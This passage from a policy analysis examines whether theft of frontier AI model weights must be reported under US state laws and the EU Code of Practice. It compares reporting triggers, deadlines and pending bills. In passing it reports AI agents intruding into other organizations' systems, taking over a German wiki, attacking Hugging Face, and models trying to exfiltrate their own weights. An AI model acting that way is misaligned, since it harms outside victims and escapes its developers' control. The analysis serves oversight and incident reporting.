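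Sending prompts to a hosted model isn't access to its weights, so this incident doesn't meet the state definition either. The Code's breach category is also a poor fit, because the users got in through a person's credentials, not through the model. But Anthropic was relying on restricted access to keep a dangerous model from people who might misuse it, and that restriction failed almost immediately. A signatory whose Model Report relied on such a restriction would have a strong reason to update the report after a failure like this. Weight theft is an imperfect measure of danger, since the Discord users could have done more damage with working access to Mythos than a thief could with the complete weights of LLaMA.

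The OpenAI engineer's case is the easiest to classify. Authorities arrested the engineer on 9 October 2026 for allegedly hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot reported that month that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng.

Even if a court finds the accusation true, recording a conversation is not access to weights. Executives might have discussed research methods, unreleased models or the company's security weaknesses, which could be valuable to a rival and help someone plan a theft. The state definition doesn't cover recording such discussions. The Code doesn't either, because no model was involved and a conference room isn't secure storage for anything connected with a model.

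An accusation like this gives the developer a reason to check the weight store. Some engineers have permission to open weight files, and someone willing to record executives might also be willing to copy those files. OpenAI's statement is reassuring only to the extent that its logs would have recorded such copying. If OpenAI later found from its logs that the engineer had sent a complete model elsewhere, it would have to report the transfer under the Code, whatever happened in the criminal case.

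### No confirmed theft above the thresholds

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a theft of the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or even more than the EU's threshold of 10^25. Past incidents involving weights affected only small models, and none of the incidents at frontier developers involved weights, so it is hard to judge how the weights category works in practice.

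Some thefts of model weights may never have become public. The NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu leaks all became public because somebody posted the files online. A government that stole a frontier model would almost certainly keep its copy secret, and so would a company that wanted to avoid the cost of training its own. The known cases therefore come mostly from hobbyists and careless insiders, who are the most likely to share what they have.

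Victims of an intrusion may not know it happened. When Claude models got into three outside organizations' systems during tests, two said they hadn't previously detected the activity, according to Fortune (2026). Frontier developers presumably monitor their weight stores more carefully than ordinary companies monitor their servers, but they also face more skilled attackers.

It seems very unlikely that anyone has stolen a leading model and released it openly. Thousands of people would have tested it within hours, as they did with Miqu, and the developer would have struggled to deny it. A developer could still have missed a quiet theft or kept one secret, and public evidence can't settle how likely that is.

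Outsiders would also have trouble checking the computing threshold after a theft. Meta had published both numbers in the formula for LLaMA, but most leading developers no longer publish either for their best models. Someone with the stolen file could count the weights but not determine the number of training tokens, so a researcher who found an unidentified model online could often only estimate whether the law applied. The developer would know, and the laws leave the first decision about reporting to the developer.

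### Results for each event

The table also includes a 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, in which a hacker read internal discussions but did not reach the systems that held the models. The harm column lists only deaths and injuries that someone has publicly linked to the event.

| Event | Act | Threshold | Harm | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI leak, 2022 | Intruder took complete weights and code | Below both | None known | Not reportable | Not reportable |
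| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Unknown person shared complete weights that Meta had given to researchers | Below both, at 5.5 × 10^23 | None known | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Miqu leak, 2024 | Customer's employee shared a compressed copy of the weights | Almost certainly below both | None known | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Linwei Ding's theft from Google, 2022–2023 | Employee took documents about chips and software, not weights | No model taken; Google's largest published model was below both | None known | Not reportable | Not reportable |
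| Intrusion at OpenAI, 2023 | Hacker read internal discussions, not weights | GPT-4 probably above the EU's and below California's, by outside estimates | None known | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic, 2026 | AI agents reached business data, not weights | Above both | None known | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| Recording device at OpenAI, 2026 | Engineer accused of recording conversations; no sign of access to weights | Almost certainly above both | None known | Not reportable | Not reportable |

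All seven events fail the injury requirement, more than fail any other requirement. In California, that alone means none of them would have been reportable under the weights category, even if every model had been above the threshold and every intruder had taken complete weights.

In the EU, by contrast, the seven events fall outside the reporting rules for different reasons. The three leaked models were trained with too little computing power, while the other four events don't qualify mainly because nobody took weights. If the three leaked models had been trained with enough computing power, their developers would have had to report all three leaks under the Code.

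## Should access without harm be reportable?

California's requirement of a death or injury excludes all seven events. That requirement makes sense if the reports are meant to record harm, but much less sense if officials are supposed to use them to prevent it.

The case for making theft reportable in itself has four premises: nobody can get stolen weights back, misuse may come months after the theft and be hard to connect to it, authorities can act only if someone tells them early, and reporting places little burden on the developer. The first two premises are solid, but the last two are true only with qualifications.

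### The case for reporting theft alone

The premise about recall has few exceptions. Police who catch a thief within days might seize the only copy, but that is a reason to call them quickly. A stolen model also becomes less of a threat as free models catch up with it. In the hospital example, suppose free models caught up in December, nine months after the theft. Officials would have eight months to respond if the developer reported the theft when it noticed it in April, but only two if it reported the theft after the patient's death in October.

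Misuse is hard to trace, which is an even better reason to drop the injury condition. As in the hospital example, investigators could rarely link a death to a stolen model. The condition works even worse for espionage. A foreign government might use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research, or to find software flaws to save for a future conflict. Neither use injures anyone at the time, and the government would try to hide both.

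Arnold and Llerena also object that such conditions require the developer to know how dangerous an event was before reporting it, when the purpose of a report is to produce that information. They propose requiring reports of model theft and loss of control "even in the absence of harm".

The premise about authorities is weaker. OES can't delete a copy from a server abroad, and much of its work is preparing for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Arnold and Llerena themselves warn that if reports stay inside a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting without getting most of the benefit.

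A useful response to a theft would need other organizations. The FBI could look for the thief, and other developers could check whether the same intruder had broken into their systems. The developer could use its original model to search hospital software for the flaws that the stolen copy would be likely to find, so that the software's makers could fix them before anyone exploited them. But a developer could start most of this by calling the FBI, without any new law. Intelligence agencies might also detect a theft before the developer does. A legal duty therefore matters most when the developer would prefer not to report the theft.

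A report that comes too late to stop a theft can still be useful as evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious risks. A legislature deciding how much security to require would want to know whether anyone had stolen a frontier model.

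The burden of reporting depends on what the report must include. Arnold and Llerena point out that existing state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. They argue that a duty this light can cover a wider range of events, and that lawmakers can limit more onerous disclosures to narrow categories. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can easily write a few paragraphs. Most of the burden comes from deciding whether the event qualifies, having lawyers check the wording, and accepting the risk that the report leaks.

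### Objections to a broader duty

The most obvious objection is that officials would receive too many reports. AI companies deal with phishing emails, lost laptops and stolen passwords all the time, and an agency that heard about all of them could easily overlook a serious one. OES's spokesperson told Mission Local, reasonably, that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

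However, the statement was about the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody is known to have taken weights. A rule limited to weights would leave out nearly all the everyday incidents. Even without an injury condition, it would not have required anyone to report Ding's theft, Cathedral's intrusion or the recording device at OpenAI. OES's statement is a good argument against a general cyber reporting duty for AI companies, but it has little bearing on whether they should report stolen weights.

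Over-reporting is a more serious problem for minor events inside a company. An engineer who has moved to another team might keep an old permission by mistake and open a weight file out of habit. That is arguably unauthorized access, but officials don't need to know about it. California's breach notification law for personal data has an exception for employees who acquire data in good faith for their employer's purposes, and a rule on weights could include a similar one.

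Developers also receive many weak signals that turn out to mean nothing. Suppose the software guarding a weight store raises 1,000 alerts a year, two of which are caused by real intrusions. If the developer had to report every alert, 998 of its reports would be false alarms. If it had to report only when its staff had found good evidence that an outsider had read the weights, it might send two or three. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors", and a single unexplained login is hardly actionable.

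Several weak signals can together be strong evidence. If three developers report odd logins from the same rented server in the same week, an agency that sees all three reports can recognize a coordinated campaign that no single developer could. This advantage of central reporting depends on the agency having staff who can compare the reports and the legal power to warn the companies. It also supports voluntary sharing of weak signals more than it supports fining companies that fail to report them.

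A report can create a security risk. If it explains how the intruder got in and which defences failed, it could help another intruder who obtained it, and the government agencies that receive reports do get hacked. A foreign intelligence service that had stolen the weights would also want to know how much the developer had discovered. These risks are a strong reason to keep technical details out of the first report and to restrict who can read the rest. They are a weak reason to wait for an injury, because a report sent afterwards would contain the same sensitive details, and the developer might still not have fixed every weakness.

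The people who understand an intrusion best are usually the ones trying to stop it, and a duty to report within days could take them away from that work. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only a simple notice when a fuller report would interfere with the response. The developer would provide the details after dealing with the incident or when officials ask for them. This answers most of the objection, though even a short notice would take some of the engineers' time, since executives and lawyers will probably want them to check it.

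A broader duty could also discourage developers from looking for intrusions. A company that doesn't record who reads its weights will rarely discover anything it has to report, while a competitor with excellent records might report several times a year and look less secure. This is less of a problem when only harm is reportable, because an injury is harder to ignore than an unread log. The best answer is to require the records as well. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends specifying what data frontier developers must preserve. If that data included a record of every read of the weight store, developers would gain much less by not looking.

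Experience from other industries gives limited support for reporting harmless events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. It cites a study estimating that the Federal Aviation Administration's systems captured 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. This shows that people will routinely report events even when nobody gets hurt. However, unauthorized access to model weights may be harder to detect than a bird strike, which is often obvious to the crew, and attackers could use incident reports to improve their next attempt. The paper also excludes attacks by outsiders, so its findings apply only indirectly to theft.

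They also find that few systems successfully combine learning from incidents with punishing those responsible, because the two goals often require opposite designs. Companies are less likely to report candidly to an agency that can fine them for what they reveal. A duty to report theft without harm is mainly useful for learning and prevention, so lawmakers should design it for those goals. They could still punish a developer for hiding a theft without punishing it for the theft itself.

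Together, these objections support a short first report, strict limits on who can read it and an exception for trivial access, but none is a good reason to wait until someone is hurt. They also show that lawmakers who remove the injury condition must choose another event to trigger the duty to report.

### Four possible triggers

Suppose an intruder uses a stolen administrator's password to log in to the storage system that holds a leading closed model's weights. The logs show that the intruder's software read the complete two-terabyte file into the memory of a machine inside the developer's network, but not whether a copy left that machine. The developer keeps records of outbound traffic for only 30 days and discovers the intrusion after 45.

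If unauthorized access triggers the reporting duty, the developer must report it even when no harm follows. The developer can establish access from its own logs, without guessing what the intruder did next. But the rule treats a serious intrusion the same as an employee's mistake or a brief look at one shard of the weights. It also doesn't cover an intruder stopped only by the last defence.

If only confirmed exfiltration must be reported, the developer doesn't have to report the intrusion, because it can't prove that a copy left. This rule produces fewer reports and almost no false alarms, but it rewards the developer for deleting its traffic records after 30 days. A company that had kept them for a year might have found the transfer and had to report it. Lawmakers could partly fix this by writing the law to presume that a copy left whenever an intruder has read most of the file, unless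 the developer has evidence that it didn't. The developer would then have to report this intrusion.

A trigger based on increased risk requires more judgment. California's vetoed SB 1047, as quoted by the National Law Review, covered theft of weights and unauthorized access to them if the incident "demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm". The developer in the example could argue that nothing demonstrates an increase, since it has no evidence that a copy exists. An official could answer that a substantial chance that a criminal has a dangerous model is already an increase in risk. Both positions are fairly reasonable if the chance is 30 percent.

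This trigger usefully ignores thefts that hardly matter, but someone has to measure how dangerous the stolen model is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, whose evaluations of severe risk rely on methods that don't yet exist. A developer shouldn't have to work out how to measure that danger in the week after a break-in.

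Whether the near-miss trigger applies depends on which harm the intruder nearly caused. In a near miss between two aircraft, the danger is over once they have separated, but a theft of weights can still cause harm while the thief may have a copy. So if the relevant harm is death, nobody can yet say that the theft ultimately caused none. A developer could even argue that the theft of its weights isn't a near miss yet because it might still lead to a disaster, which would be an absurd reason not to report it.

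Treating the loss of a copy as the harm is clearer. The intrusion in the example is then at least a near miss, because the intruder was in a position to take the weights and may have done so. A near-miss trigger also covers intruders who fail at the last step, whom the other rules mostly leave out. But it can't be the only trigger, because a confirmed theft is no longer a near miss.

The table shows how the four triggers would apply to this intrusion and four other events. For near misses, the loss of a copy counts as the harm.

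| Event | Access alone | Confirmed exfiltration | Evidence of increased risk | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder reads the complete weights of a leading model, with no proof of copying | Report | No report | Disputed | Report |
| Intruder copies a leading closed model | Report | Report | Report | No report, because the theft succeeded |
| Intruder copies an old model that is worse than free ones | Report | Report | Probably no report | No report, because the theft succeeded |
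| Intruder defeats every defence except the last and never reads the weights | No report | No report | Disputed | Report |
| Employee opens a weight file by mistake | Report | No report | No report | No report |

The best single trigger is probably unauthorized access to a substantial part of the weights, with an exception for employees who act in good faith. It would cover the intrusion in the example without requiring the developer to prove a transfer or predict a disaster. Near misses are also worth reporting, but not all of them urgently. Large frontier developers already send the states regular summaries of some internal risk assessments, and a similar summary could include intrusions that nearly reached the weights.

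### What the pending proposals would change

The July 2026 text of the original FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, has the same four categories of critical safety incident as the state laws, but doesn't require a death or injury for incidents involving weights or loss of control (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The intrusion in the example would therefore be reportable under the bill. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four categories don't require harm. The bill covers access to weights, their exfiltration and their modification, though the summary in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) mentions only the first two.

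The change would also make the emergency rule, which the bill shares with SB 53, much more useful. The theft itself would be a critical safety incident, so a developer that learned of a plan to use its stolen model to attack a hospital would have to alert law enforcement before anyone was hurt.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill, which went to committee on 23 July. Representative Trahan has since released a revised version. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with her, has not formally joined the new one. They say the revision has no binding federal safety standards, but don't discuss its definition of an incident.

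According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the original bill would override state laws such as SB 53. The revision leaves stronger state laws in place. If the revision keeps the July definition of an incident, a developer might have to tell the Commerce Department about a theft of weights in April but tell California only if someone later died.

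The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a less prominent bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran proposed in June, covers weights in the most detail. It applies to unauthorized access to weights, theft, and attempted theft with a "credible prospect" of success, and it does not require that anyone be injured. It also covers behavior suggesting that a model is trying to exfiltrate weights by itself outside a testing environment. Moran thought that separating incident reporting from broader AI legislation might improve its chances of bipartisan support, according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS.

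Moran's definition of weights also settles some questions about partial copies, because it covers parameters that are "sufficient to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable the operational use of the model". A compressed copy that still works would count, but a single shard or an encrypted file without the key probably wouldn't. Someone who took one shard a week might still be attempting a theft with a credible prospect of success, so the developer might not have to wait for the last shard before reporting.

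The bill also has a near-miss clause, but it applies only when something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented the harm, such as luck or a user's lack of skill. The clause could apply if an intruder's laptop broke down just before the transfer, provided that the theft would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety. It wouldn't apply if the developer's limit on outbound traffic stopped the transfer, though the bill's provision on attempted theft still might. The distinction is sensible up to a point, since a safeguard that works is less worrying than a lucky escape. But officials can also learn from an attack that got past four of a developer's five defences, especially if other developers have only four.

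GovAI's first recommendation is to extend mandatory reporting to near misses. The brief's published summary is mainly about AI agents that misbehave and doesn't mention weights, but the recommendation could make many more weight thefts reportable. Under the state definition, a near miss would be unauthorized access to weights that could have resulted in death or injury but did not. The theft of almost any model with dangerous capabilities could qualify, so adding near misses might have nearly the same effect as deleting the injury condition. Lawmakers would do better to delete the condition, since developers could otherwise dispute what "could have" means after every theft.

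GovAI also wants reporting rules to cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues that frontier AI development is as "security-critical" as civilian nuclear power and aviation, but proposes a mandatory regime only for incidents after deployment. Such a regime could miss the theft of an unreleased model.

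The other federal proposals are less clear about weights. The SAFE AI Act would require incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but the announcement doesn't mention weights. Hashim and colleagues write that the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. These evaluators might hear about a theft even without a specific duty to report one.

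Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues don't say whether the act covers stolen weights. If it doesn't, it would have a gap, because a thief who posted a model online would in effect release it without approval. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents and be able to shut down their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), which doesn't mention weights. This bill has a similar limitation, because a developer couldn't shut down a thief's copy.

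The published accounts of Anthropic's circulated bill don't make clear whether it covers theft. Hashim credits it with good provisions on security protocols and handling containment failures, but doesn't mention a duty to report stolen weights. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the bill represents the proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June. Those proposals didn't cover access by itself, so if the bill follows their wording, it won't cover the intrusion in the example.

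Bot Mutiny describes a separate duty for outside evaluators, who would report to the Commerce Department imminent risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls. Theft by a person isn't on that list, although it could lead to any of the three.

None of these federal proposals had become law by early December. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

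California could change its own definition sooner. OpenAI's leaders have publicly called for a stronger SB 53 since the Hugging Face attack, according to Mission Local. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would amend the law. According to her office's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), the bill would extend incident reporting to cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents, with shorter deadlines. It would also let OES issue emergency orders to contain an incident, so the agency could act on an early warning.

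The summary of AB 1 doesn't mention weights. If the bill leaves the weights category as it is, California will require a report when a developer's model hacks another company without hurting anyone, but not when a spy steals that model's weights without hurting anyone. The legislature could close that gap by deleting "that results in death or bodily injury" from the weights category, which would restore the rule in the July 2025 draft of SB 53.

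## Deadlines and when the clock starts

From January 2027, frontier developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, while California allows 15 days. If someone steals a model's weights, the 12-day difference matters much less than what starts the clock. Both state deadlines start when the developer learns of a death or injury that resulted from the theft, whereas the EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days from roughly when they learn of the theft itself.

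### The time limits

| Rule | Time allowed | Event that starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovering the critical safety incident |
| New York | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| All three states, imminent danger | 24 hours | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
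| AI Act without the Code | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
| Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| Code, other serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the deadline can run from a developer's determination that an incident occurred or from its reasonable belief that one did. The earlier date should count. A company normally believes something before it formally determines that it is true, so if developers could choose the later date, the words about reasonable belief would have almost no effect, and courts usually avoid readings like that. The Illinois General Assembly left determination out, so the question doesn't arise there. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor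 Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, gave the New York deadline as 72 hours from a determination alone, and a compliance team that still relies on accounts from that winter could start counting too late.

The 24-hour rule requires the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. In California and New York, the ordinary duty to report is "subject to" this rule. The better reading is that the developer must both alert the police and report to the state, because the two duties don't conflict and nothing obliges the police to inform the state agency. However, a developer could argue that a call to the police replaces the state report.

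The Code's deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the Future of Life Institute copy does not define. It can also be unclear which deadline applies. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has filed an EU report about the German website that its agents took over, but nobody has explained under which obligation. TNW points out that there is no obvious deadline when a model misbehaves without concrete consequences. The deadline for theft of weights is easier to identify because the Code names that type of incident.

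### What the developer has to know

SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", and neither does the reporting page of Cal OES, the state's emergency office, titled *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. In everyday English, discovering something means finding out that it is true, which suggests that suspicion isn't enough. California courts have read the word more broadly when deciding how long people have to sue. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that a woman's time to sue over a drug her mother had taken began when she suspected, or should have suspected, wrongdoing. A court might apply the same idea to SB 53, which it must interpret liberally. But *Jolly* was about losing the right to sue, and a court may be more reluctant to fine a company for not reporting something it only should have suspected.

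New York and Illinois use a reasonable belief test, which requires more than a hunch but less than proof. The test is objective, so the 72 hours begin once the developer has facts that would convince a reasonable person that an incident occurred, even if the company's executives are still unconvinced. If the deadline ran only from the company's own determination, the company could delay the report by putting off that determination.

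Under the Code, the clock starts when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". This makes sense for a cyberattack, because a developer may read about the attack weeks before it learns that its model was involved. In a theft of weights, the model is what was stolen, so the developer learns of the incident and the model's involvement at the same time.

The Code also covers cases where signatories "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model led to the breach. Read literally, this lowers the standard for the causal link but not for the breach itself, so a signatory could claim that a suspected theft isn't reportable until somebody confirms it. That would be strange, because companies often can't confirm a breach for weeks. The AI Office could sensibly follow European data protection regulators, who treat a company as aware of a data breach once it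 is reasonably certain that one has happened, and allow a short investigation first.

It is also unclear whether the clock can start before the developer knows that the event is legally reportable. Suppose the developer knows that a patient died after criminals used its stolen model, but its lawyers spend three weeks debating whether the theft "resulted in" the death. In New York and Illinois, the clock probably starts when the developer learns the facts, whatever the lawyers decide. California's wording is less clear, but "discovering the critical safety incident" more naturally means discovering the events than finishing the legal analysis.

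### Whose knowledge counts

In a large company, the person who first sees the evidence may be several steps below anyone who can authorize a report. Suppose an analyst finds records of an intruder in the weight store on day 23, the security chief hears about it on day 25, and the lawyers hear on day 27. Under the Code, the report would be due on day 28, 30 or 32, depending on whose knowledge counts. If a 72-hour rule covered the incident and the analyst's knowledge counted, the report would be due on day 26, before the lawyers had heard about the intruder.

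None of the frontier AI laws settles whether an analyst's knowledge of an intrusion starts the clock. General law suggests that it does, at least in California. The Civil Code there treats a principal as having notice of whatever its agent knows and should, with ordinary care, pass on, and reporting intrusions is an analyst's job. The federal health privacy rules are more explicit. They count what any member of the workforce knows, or would have known with reasonable diligence, except the person who committed the breach. The frontier AI laws need the same exception, because otherwise the clock would start as soon as a dishonest engineer copied the weights.

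A contractor hired to watch the developer's logs is probably in the same position as the analyst. A cloud company that finds an intruder on its own machines is less likely to be the developer's agent. If it waits ten days to tell the developer, the developer's reporting period probably starts only then. The developer can shorten this delay by requiring prompt notice in its contract with the cloud company, which it has good reason to do even without a reporting law.

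Evidence of an incident reportable under state law may also be divided between people who never talk to each other. The analyst knows about the theft, while someone in the press office reads a story about a hospital death that mentions the developer's model. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, and accepted that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. Other courts have been more skeptical of combining employees' knowledge in this way, but a developer would be unwise to rely on that. It can avoid the problem by sending all reports of stolen weights and injuries to one team.

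A monitoring program might detect a theft on day 20 and write a report that nobody opens until day 23. The clock probably starts when an employee reads the report, because the program isn't a person whose knowledge counts as the company's. But a company that lets an AI system sort its alerts, and then ignores the ones marked urgent, will have trouble convincing a court that it learned of the theft only when someone read the report.

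OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows how late a developer can learn of an incident. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) notes that OpenAI said it became aware of the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed it, although OpenAI's own models had carried it out. The Code's five days would therefore have begun only after that disclosure, when the attack was already over.

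### Can a developer delay the clock by not investigating?

A developer can delay a state deadline by not investigating, at least for a while. Once a developer knows the facts, the reasonable belief test stops it from refusing to draw an obvious conclusion. But if nobody opens the logs after the alert on day 20, the developer may have no facts to support any belief. The three reporting sections don't require it to investigate.

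A large frontier developer could be fined for ignoring an alert about its weight store if its published framework promised to investigate every such alert, even if its reporting deadline never started. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to monitor for unauthorized access to weights and to set up procedures for distinguishing a technical bug from a critical safety incident within New York's 72-hour reporting deadline.

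The Code is stricter because it requires signatories to look for serious incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers, and to make it easy for outsiders to report them. Signatories must also investigate the causes and effects of the incidents they find. A signatory that deliberately avoided learning about a theft would break these commitments even if it never missed the five-day deadline. But the Code sets no time limit for the investigation, so a slow investigation is harder to challenge than a failure to investigate.

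Officials would also need a way to notice the delay. The state reports must give the date of the incident but not the date the developer learned of it. An official who reads that a theft took place in March and a death in October can't tell from those dates whether the report is on time. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk AI systems such as hiring software, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), is a better model. It has separate fields for when the company detected the incident and when it realized the incident was reportable. A long gap between the two dates would give officials a reason to ask about the delay. The states could easily add both fields to their forms.

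### One theft under every regime

Suppose all the laws are in force, and the developer has signed the Code and already sells the model in the EU. An intruder breaks in on day 0. Monitoring software raises an alert on day 20, and on day 23 the developer finds evidence that the intruder had access to the weight store. On day 31 it confirms that the intruder copied the complete weights. On day 120 it learns that a patient has died as a result.

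| Day | What the developer learns | State deadlines | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None | None |
| 20 | An alert | None | Probably none |
| 23 | Evidence of access to the weight store | None | Report due on day 28, if the clock starts here |
| 31 | Confirmation of copying | None | Report due on day 36, if the clock starts here |
| 120 | A resulting death | New York and Illinois: day 123; California: day 135 | Report of the death due on day 130 |

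None of the state clocks, including the 24-hour one, can start before day 120, because only the death makes the theft a critical safety incident. If the criminals were still attacking hospitals on day 120, the 24-hour rule might apply, and the developer would then have to alert an authority by day 121.

Under the Code, whether the clock starts on day 23 or day 31 depends on what the developer found. If the records from day 23 show that the intruder's software read a large part of the file, the five days should start then, even without proof that a copy left the developer's systems. If they show only a login to the store, the developer could reasonably spend a few days finding out what the intruder did there. The alert on day 20 is probably too weak to start the clock unless it was unusually specific.

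The AI Office would therefore receive a report between 87 and 107 days before any of the three states. Cutting California's deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would make its report due only 12 days earlier. If California instead kept the 15 days but started them when the developer confirmed the copying, the report would be due on day 46, 89 days earlier than now.

The awareness standard matters more when the cause of death is uncertain. Suppose the developer hears of the death on day 120 but has no reason to connect it to the theft. On day 140 an investigator tells the developer that the criminals' messages mention the stolen model, and on day 160 the police find the weights on the criminals' server. In New York and Illinois, the messages probably support a reasonable belief, so the report is due on day 143. If "discovering" means confirming, California's report isn't due until day 175, which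 is 32 days later. The different standard accounts for 20 of those days and the longer deadline for the other 12.

A developer that hadn't signed the Code would probably have nothing to report under the AI Act until day 120 either. It would then have to report without undue delay, and how many days that allows is debatable.

### First reports and later corrections

A developer that reports quickly will often get something wrong. On day 28 the developer in the example doesn't know whether the intruder copied the weights, and findings that look final after a week can change completely after a month. Waiting for certainty would make reports more accurate, but by then the intruder's server may be gone, along with the hosting company's records of who rented it.

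How much accuracy matters depends partly on what officials will do with the report. The legal think tank LawAI argues that mandatory reporting helps close the gap between what companies and governments know, and prepares governments for future events. A government can wait two months for a reliable account if it wants to learn from a theft, but it needs to hear within days, even if the report is incomplete, if it wants to warn other developers about the same intruder. The legislatures don't seem to have matched their deadlines to these aims carefully. California's findings, in AGORA's copy, refer to monitoring, assessing and responding to risks. The findings in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* mention only monitoring, yet New York has the much shorter deadline.

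A short notice followed by a fuller account serves both aims, and the Code works roughly this way. The initial report covers seven items, including approximate dates, the chain of events, the developer's response and any recommendations to officials. The root-cause analysis can come later. According to act legal, providers have to report what they know and record what is missing. On day 28, the developer could report that someone used a stolen password to reach the weight store, that it has revoked the password and saved the logs, and that it doesn't yet know whether the intruder took a copy of the weights. It could also recommend that the AI Office warn other companies that use the same login software.

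While the incident is unresolved, signatories must update the report at least every four weeks, so a developer that first reported on day 28 would owe updates by days 56, 84 and 112. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Under the glossary, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. Resolution can't require recovering the weights, or most cases would never end. If the developer finished those measures on day 90, its final report would be due by day 150. The death on day 120 would still need a report by day 130. The developer probably couldn't combine that report with those on the theft, because the Code allows this only for similar incidents.

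The four-week interval between reports can delay important corrections. The developer confirms the copying on day 31, three days after telling the AI Office that it didn't know whether the weights had been copied. Unless the confirmation counts as a new breach with its own five-day deadline, the developer could wait until day 56 to correct the report. The AI Office would then have spent 25 days treating the theft as only possible when the developer knew it was real. A duty to send important corrections within a day or two would prevent this delay without adding much work.

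The European Commission published a form for serious-incident reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Act legal noticed that the form has no field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final. Officials who receive several versions will have to work out which one is current unless the developer tells them.

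The states are weaker on follow-up. Under all three laws, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one but doesn't have to. A New York developer could report after 72 hours that it was still investigating how the thief got in, find out a week later and never report the answer. The short deadline makes this worse because a developer with less time will leave more out of its first report. Requiring amendments would probably improve the New York and Illinois laws more than any change to their 72-hour deadlines.

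Fear of mistakes is a poor reason to report late. The good-faith exception to the ban on misleading statements should protect a careful first report that turns out to be wrong, but there is no such exception for late reports. New York allows fines when a large developer fails to report an incident "as required", so one that reports on the tenth day could be fined.

California's AB 1 would set shorter deadlines than any of these laws. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would have 24 hours to report an incident to the government, and one hour to tell an authority if lives are at imminent risk. The summary doesn't specify what starts either period. If the bill keeps the word "discovering" and the weights category from current law, the California report in the example would be due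 on day 121 instead of day 135, still about three months after the developer confirmed the theft.

A 24-hour deadline allows enough time to write a few sentences, which is sufficient if the law also requires a fuller account later. A one-hour deadline allows only a phone call, often from an engineer who hasn't had time to check anything. That is reasonable if a stolen model is attacking a hospital, because a false alarm does little harm compared with a late warning. OES already runs a warning center that answers calls day and night. But the hour should start when someone at the company has good reason to think people are in danger. If it started with the first unexplained alert, developers would either make dozens of pointless calls or teach their engineers to be slow to recognize an emergency.

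## Who receives a report, what it contains and who else may see it

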